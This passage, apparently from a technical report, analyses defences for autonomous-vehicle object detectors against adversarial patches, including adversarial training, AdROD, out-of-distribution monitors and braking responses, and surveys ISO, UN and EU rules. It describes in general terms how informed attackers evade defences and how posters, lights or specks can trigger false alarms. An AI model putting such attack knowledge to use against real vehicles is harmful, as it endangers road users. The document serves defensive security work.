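Training on stop signs protected stop-sign detection very well and helped somewhat with cars and traffic lights, but it did not protect the detection of people. It also lowered mAP on clean COCO images from 56.2% to 53.9%, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. That loss of accuracy affects every drive, with or without an attacker.

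*PBCAT* (2025) notes that most research on adversarial training deals with faint changes to the images given to classifiers, and proposes a single training method to defend against both patches and adversarial textures, which can cover a whole object. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that starting from a backbone already trained on attacked images was essential for a robust detector. A builder who follows this advice changes the features the monitor uses, and so has to rebuild and recalibrate the monitor.

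A detector can also have limited sensitivity by design. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, put a Lipschitz constraint on a single-stage detector, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert \le K\,\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

Large images and patches are difficult for this approach, as a hypothetical calculation shows. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value in the example frame by 8 levels out of 255 produces a change with a length of about 76. K for that score would have to be less than 0.003 to keep a confidence of 0.72 from falling below 0.5. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels can produce a change with a length of up to 173, which would require K to be less than half that limit. Such a tight limit could also stop the detector from responding to real pedestrians.

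### Changing the detector for every frame

AdROD makes the detector a moving target. A generator network turns random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights, so that the vehicle can run slightly different detectors on every frame. For a layer with weights Θ, the new weights are

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA,$$

where B and A are two thin matrices. For a layer of 256 by 256 weights, the generator has to produce only 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536 if each matrix has a rank of 4. The same random numbers also determine how the software shuffles the pixels within every block of 4 by 4, and each generated detector learns to read images shuffled in its own way. Training uses only clean images.

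AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors beside the original. It keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. It also keeps less confident boxes if the ten detectors disagree strongly about whether an object is there. Suppose five detectors give a sign hidden by an attack an objectness score of 0.1 and five give it 0.5, while all ten give a stain on a wall 0.3. Both average 0.3, but only the sign's scores vary. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that attacked objects tended to cause more disagreement than ordinary false boxes.

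The disagreement could also serve as a monitor score that doesn't depend on the features being rare. But Wu, Guo and colleagues used it to recover boxes rather than raise alarms, and didn't test whether fog or unfamiliar objects also cause disagreement.

Its clean mAP is 54.1%, about the same as after adversarial training. Running all the detectors takes 13.1 times as long as running one, so the test computer processes only 5.4 frames a second. AdROD-II takes only 1.03 times as long as a single detector until it detects a disappearance, and averages 13.9 frames a second under attack. Neither version deals with creation attacks.

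On a private road, AdROD-I cut a printed patch's average success rate to 2.5%. The defences worked less well in a third-party vehicle security challenge, where the camera had a wider view and the sign looked smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. These rates are consistent with a sample of as few as 29 frames, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the patch clearly remained a threat with either defence.

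Attackers who knew how AdROD works, but not its random numbers, raised their success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. Wu, Guo and colleagues interpret this as robustness. However, patches made against ten generated detectors at once succeeded only 15.3% to 18.4% of the time, less often than the ready-made patch, and lost most of their effect on the undefended detector. Doing worse than a ready-made attack suggests that the search for a better patch failed, so 25.7% is only a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve.

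Random defences in general also warrant caution. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, questions the common belief that randomness makes attacks harder to find. If all the generated detectors share a weakness, an attacker can find it without knowing which ones the vehicle will use next.

### The checks compared

All checks that can raise an alarm share the vehicle's limit on false alarms. If the maker accepts one false alarm every ten hours and runs four checks, each can average only one every 40 hours, unless their false alarms coincide. How much another check helps depends on whether it catches attacks the others miss. Two checks that each miss 40% of attacks would together miss 16% if their misses were independent, but still 40% if both missed the same attacks, such as smooth patches.

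A feature monitor and a check for objects that suddenly disappear are a reasonable pair because they use different evidence and the check adds almost no computation. Combining two methods that both look for busy textures would improve detection much less.

| Check | What it assumes | Best suited to | Likely to miss | Response to natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature monitor | Attacks produce unusual features | Changes that affect many neurons | Small patches; informed attackers | Designed for it, with mixed results |
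| Pixel rules (Feng, Jha and Prakash) | Patches have busy textures or odd colours | Ready-made patches that create objects | Small, grey or broken-up patches | May alter unfamiliar colours |
| *Segment and Complete* | The rough mask is nearly right | Square, noisy patches | Smooth or irregular patches | Not designed for it |
| Over-activation analysis | The patch makes a region respond too strongly | Patches with strong signals | Attacks that imitate an empty scene | Might flag some strange objects |
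| *DetectorGuard* | The patch is within the stated limits | Hiding certified objects | Creation; larger patches | Might flag objects without a box |
| Sudden disappearance (AdROD-II) | The detector found the object before the attack | Hiding that starts during the approach | Hiding from first sight; creation | May react to fog or glare |
| AD² (Sahu and colleagues) | The attack is one of three known kinds | Blur, ghost objects, interference | Possibly any other attack | Has no label for it |
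| Size against depth | The depth sensor is right | Pictures of the wrong size | Life-size pictures; altered signs | Depends on the sensor |
| Adversarial training | The attack resembles those in training | Familiar attacks | New patches and objects | Raises no alarm |
| AdROD-I | A patch can't fool most of the generated detectors | Hiding with patches | Creation; stronger informed attacks | Untested |

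## Deciding what the vehicle does after an alarm, and what evidence is enough

An alarm helps only if the vehicle acts on it in time. Hodge and colleagues expect developers to decide before deployment on a strategy for responding immediately to each alert, assessing its impact, and fixing the cause. The immediate response can be to ignore the frame, rely on other sensors, slow down, hand control to a person, or stop.

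### Matching the response to the time available

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. If the monitor raises an alarm only after ten abnormal frames, at 20 frames a second, that takes half a second, and the car travels 6.9 metres before the alarm. With hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs another 16 metres to stop.

Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Ignoring the delay in the brakes, a car that brakes hard on the first abnormal frame stops about 4 metres short. If it waits for a time t before braking, and D is the distance to the pedestrian, it arrives at a speed of

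$$v_{impact} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(D - vt)}.$$

If the car waits ten frames before braking hard, it arrives at 22 km/h. If it also brakes gently during that half second, at 2 metres per second squared, it arrives at 9 km/h, and a false alarm would slow it by less than 4 km/h. A builder can therefore keep the ten-frame rule for hard braking and start gentle braking at the first frame.

| Response | Time and distance at 50 km/h | Best suited to | Main danger |
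|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the frame | 0.05 seconds, 0.7 m | One bad frame | Correct boxes are lost too |
| Rely on other sensors | Almost none if they are already running | Solid obstacles | Lidar and radar can't read a sign |
| Slow gently to 30 km/h | 2.8 seconds, 31 m | Fog, or an alarm with no clear cause | Too little for an obstacle close ahead |
| Hand over | 10 seconds or more, at least 139 m | Conditions the car can foresee | The person isn't ready |
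| Stop gently | 6.9 seconds, 48 m | Conditions in which the car can't continue | Stopping in an unsafe place |
| Stop hard | 2.3 seconds, 16 m | A confirmed obstacle | A collision from behind |

Ignoring frames becomes dangerous when the alarm lasts. If the software discards every box in an abnormal frame and the tracker counts each absence as a missed detection, a car with Apollo's tracking settings will lose track of every object after six such frames. This has the same effect as a hiding attack, but on every object instead of one pedestrian. The tracker should instead keep its existing tracks during an alarm and treat their positions as increasingly uncertain.

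Handing control to the driver is too slow for most attacks. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, gives a driver who doesn't respond at least ten seconds before the car begins an emergency manoeuvre. A car that first detects a stop sign at 45 metres passes it in about three seconds. Under the UN rules published on EUR-Lex, the driver of a car with a driver-assistance system is always responsible, so handing over control means warning a driver who should already be watching the road.

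A proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety group would require an automated system to keep safe control until the hand-over is complete, and to stop the vehicle if there isn't enough time. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the proposal among the papers for an October 2026 meeting.

The UN's new rules on automated driving say that the vehicle should reach a "mitigated risk condition" in such cases. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes a vehicle in this condition as fully stopped with the parking brake on, and says that how it gets there depends on the situation. The engineering society SAE has proposed clarifying that a vehicle leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A monitor's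 alarm therefore can't simply cut the power, because the system still has to find a safe place to stop, possibly using the same camera that caused the alarm.

### Why fog and attacks need different responses

Fog reduces the distance at which the detector can find anything, so the vehicle should drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. If the detector reliably finds pedestrians only within 20 metres, the car takes half a second to react, and a wet road allows braking at 4 metres per second squared, then the speed has to satisfy

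$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 20,$$

which gives about 39 km/h. The car may have to drive like this for an hour. It can rely more on radar, which copes with fog better than cameras or lidar do, but it has little reason to distrust one part of the image more than another.

An attack may affect a single sign and leave the rest of the image reliable. The right response also depends on the attacker's goal. If a patch hides a pedestrian, the car should brake. If somebody projects a false stop sign beside a motorway, the car should disregard it, because the attacker wants the car to brake. If an altered sign reads 80 instead of 30, the car should keep to the lower limit. The manufacturer also needs images of the attack so that somebody can remove the pattern and warn other vehicles, but it doesn't need a report every time fog triggers an alarm.

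Slowing down helps in fog and against some attacks. For example, the patch that Wang, Luo and colleagues designed around braking distance rarely worked at the lowest speed they simulated.

If the monitor can't distinguish fog from an attack, the vehicle needs a response that is tolerable in either case. A reasonable one is to slow gently, keep existing tracks, check the path ahead with other sensors, and brake hard only if a second source confirms an obstacle. With this response, the vehicle reacts too weakly to a hidden pedestrian whom no other sensor detects, and it partly obeys a false stop sign.

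Some evidence of what caused an alarm is available while driving. Fog usually builds up gradually, affects every camera and lasts for minutes, while a patch affects one region and disappears behind the car. If ten cars raise an alarm at the same junction in clear weather, a patch or an unusual object is more likely than fog. But an attacker can imitate natural causes. The pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras, for example, produces dark images that could pass for a fault or poor lighting. A system should therefore keep its other checks running even when it classifies an alarm as "weather".

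### Alarms that somebody causes on purpose

Someone who wants to stop vehicles can attack the monitor and leave the detector alone. An attacker who wants to hide an object has to fool the detector and keep the monitor score s below the threshold τ. An attacker who wants an alarm needs only

$$s(x+\delta) \ge \tau,$$

and the detector can go on working perfectly. This is usually an easier problem. In the tests by Hashemi and colleagues, black and white specks set off the alarm on every image, and making specks takes no knowledge of the network. On a road, somebody might try dirt on the lens, a bright light or a very strange poster.

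Domeke and colleagues did something similar when their pulsed light put a security camera into its low-visibility mode. None of the studies described here has done this to a vehicle with an out-of-distribution monitor. The consequences would be most serious for driverless taxis, which have no driver to overrule the alarm. Private fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If a poster made each passing taxi stop for three minutes, and one from the same fleet arrived every five minutes, the lane would be blocked 60% of the time.

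Changing the threshold can't solve this problem, because a higher threshold makes deliberate alarms harder to cause but makes hiding attacks easier. Worst-case training involves a similar trade-off, because a monitor trained not to raise an alarm on altered streets also fails to raise one when the alteration hides a pedestrian.

The builder can set a low threshold for gentle slowing and a log entry, but require a second source for a stop, such as a depth sensor that detects something solid in the path. If a poster triggers the monitor in 90% of approaches and fools the second check in 10%, and the two are independent, it stops only 9% of cars. The monitor alone might be allowed to slow the car to 30 km/h but no further. A hard stop from that speed takes less than 6 metres. This limit gives an attacker less to gain while keeping the alarm useful. In dense fog the car may have to stop, so the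 rule needs an exception for alarms that persist over a long distance.

The vehicle also needs a way to resume driving after an alarm stops it. A remote operator could check the image and clear the vehicle to continue, but an attacker who triggers alarms at several junctions could create more cases than operators can handle. Tests should therefore measure how long vehicles stay stopped as well as how often they stop.

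Such incidents may go unreported under the rules. In a paper listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the new UN text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The United Kingdom raised other open questions in September 2026, including when a system should deactivate after such a stop and what the manufacturer must then record.

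### Standards for safety and security

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software error. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 (2022), known as SOTIF for "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards. Engineers following it identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and try to reduce both the known dangerous scenarios and the risk from unknown ones. A monitor helps mainly with the unknown scenarios. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats.

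ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) builds on the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to cover dangerous behaviour caused by errors or insufficient performance in an AI component. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

Attacks come under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. Engineers list possible attacks and rate the harm and feasibility of each. One way to rate feasibility is to consider the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. An adversarial patch is hard to rate because designing it may take months and great expertise, while copying it takes only a printer. Once somebody could plausibly publish the pattern, the rating should be based on what an attacker needs to copy the patch.

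These standards aren't laws in themselves. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in the countries that apply it, and makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types. The manufacturer must:

- assess the risks from every threat listed in Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk";
- test its protections before approval;
- include measures to detect and prevent attacks, and keep data for forensic analysis;
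- confirm at least once a year that its protections are still effective.

Annex 5 doesn't list adversarial images or patches. The closest entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. Its listed mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't stop an adversarial poster because the attacker never accesses the vehicle. In that case, the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another appropriate measure.

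The safer reading is to include patches in the assessment. The regulation defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to electrical or electronic components, which include the camera, and the duty to consider other relevant risks is broad. A maker could still argue that a poster isn't a cyber threat under that definition. The annex also lists denial of service, but its examples are floods of messages and don't include posters that make cars stop.

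### The new rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules don't cover driver assistance. Countries adopted the same requirements under two agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition of approvals.

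Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice. It therefore can't take effect before late January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. NHTSA is meanwhile revising its voluntary guidance. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

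The UN rules give an evaluator few fixed numbers to check. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This approach suits out-of-distribution monitors because their results depend so much on the test images, but a weak safety case can pass unless the assessor asks for the missing tests.

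Two more proposals for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show how the same failure could lead to different reports. If fog makes the system perform badly inside its declared domain, the maker may have to report a performance limitation. An attack would go in a cybersecurity report, aligned with Regulation 155. The cybersecurity proposal would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is one of the vehicle's computers) with wording that covers any identified threat to such a computer. This matters because patches can mislead a computer without compromising it. The maker can't choose the right report from a monitor score alone, so it has to keep the images.

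Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and to include, where appropriate, measures against "adversarial examples". But Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by vehicle type-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under vehicle law. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on approving fully automated vehicles, is one existing set of such rules. Article 15 may therefore affect what vehicle makers have to prove in the future.

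### Two kinds of proof

A safety engineer needs to know how often, in ordinary driving, the detector fails and the vehicle doesn't respond usefully. A security engineer needs to know whether an attacker within the threat model can deliberately cause such a failure. The same monitor can serve both engineers, but they need separate test results. For example, if one abnormal frame in a thousand comes from an attack, a monitor that catches 95% of natural shifts and no attacks still catches 94.9% of all abnormal frames.

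The two kinds of evidence also go out of date for different reasons. A new camera, region or detector version calls for new tests of both kinds. A newly published attack can invalidate the security evidence even if the vehicle and its roads haven't changed. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" that would avoid a new approval for every model update, but the monitor would still need to be retested after each one.

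A maker should set its pass marks before testing, because the rules set so few. The table lists the evidence that an evaluator should require. A maker that can supply only the evidence in the middle column may claim protection against natural shift, but its security assessment should assume that the monitor stops no attacks.

| Evidence | To credit the monitor against natural shift | To credit it against attacks |
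|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of the weather, places and unfamiliar objects covered, based on the operational design domain | A threat model covering hiding, creation, alteration and deliberate alarms |
| Test material | Real drives with the vehicle's own camera, including places left out of training | Digital and printed attacks over whole approaches, including adaptive ones made by independent testers |
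| Main result | The share of dangerous detector errors to which the vehicle responded in time | The share of attempts that caused the intended error without a timely response |
| Unwanted alarms | False alarm episodes per hour of new driving at the final threshold | How often a poster or light can force the car to slow or stop, and how long it takes to recover |
| Response | Track or simulator tests from the first abnormal frame until the car is safe, including hand-over | The same tests under attack, including false objects for which braking is wrong |
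| Other sensors | Their performance in the same fog, rain or darkness | Whether the attacker can deceive them too |
| Records | Images and scores that show which condition caused the alarm | Protected logs that allow forensic analysis |
| Repeat tests | After any change to the detector, camera or operational design domain | After the same changes and after relevant new attacks, with a review at least once a year |
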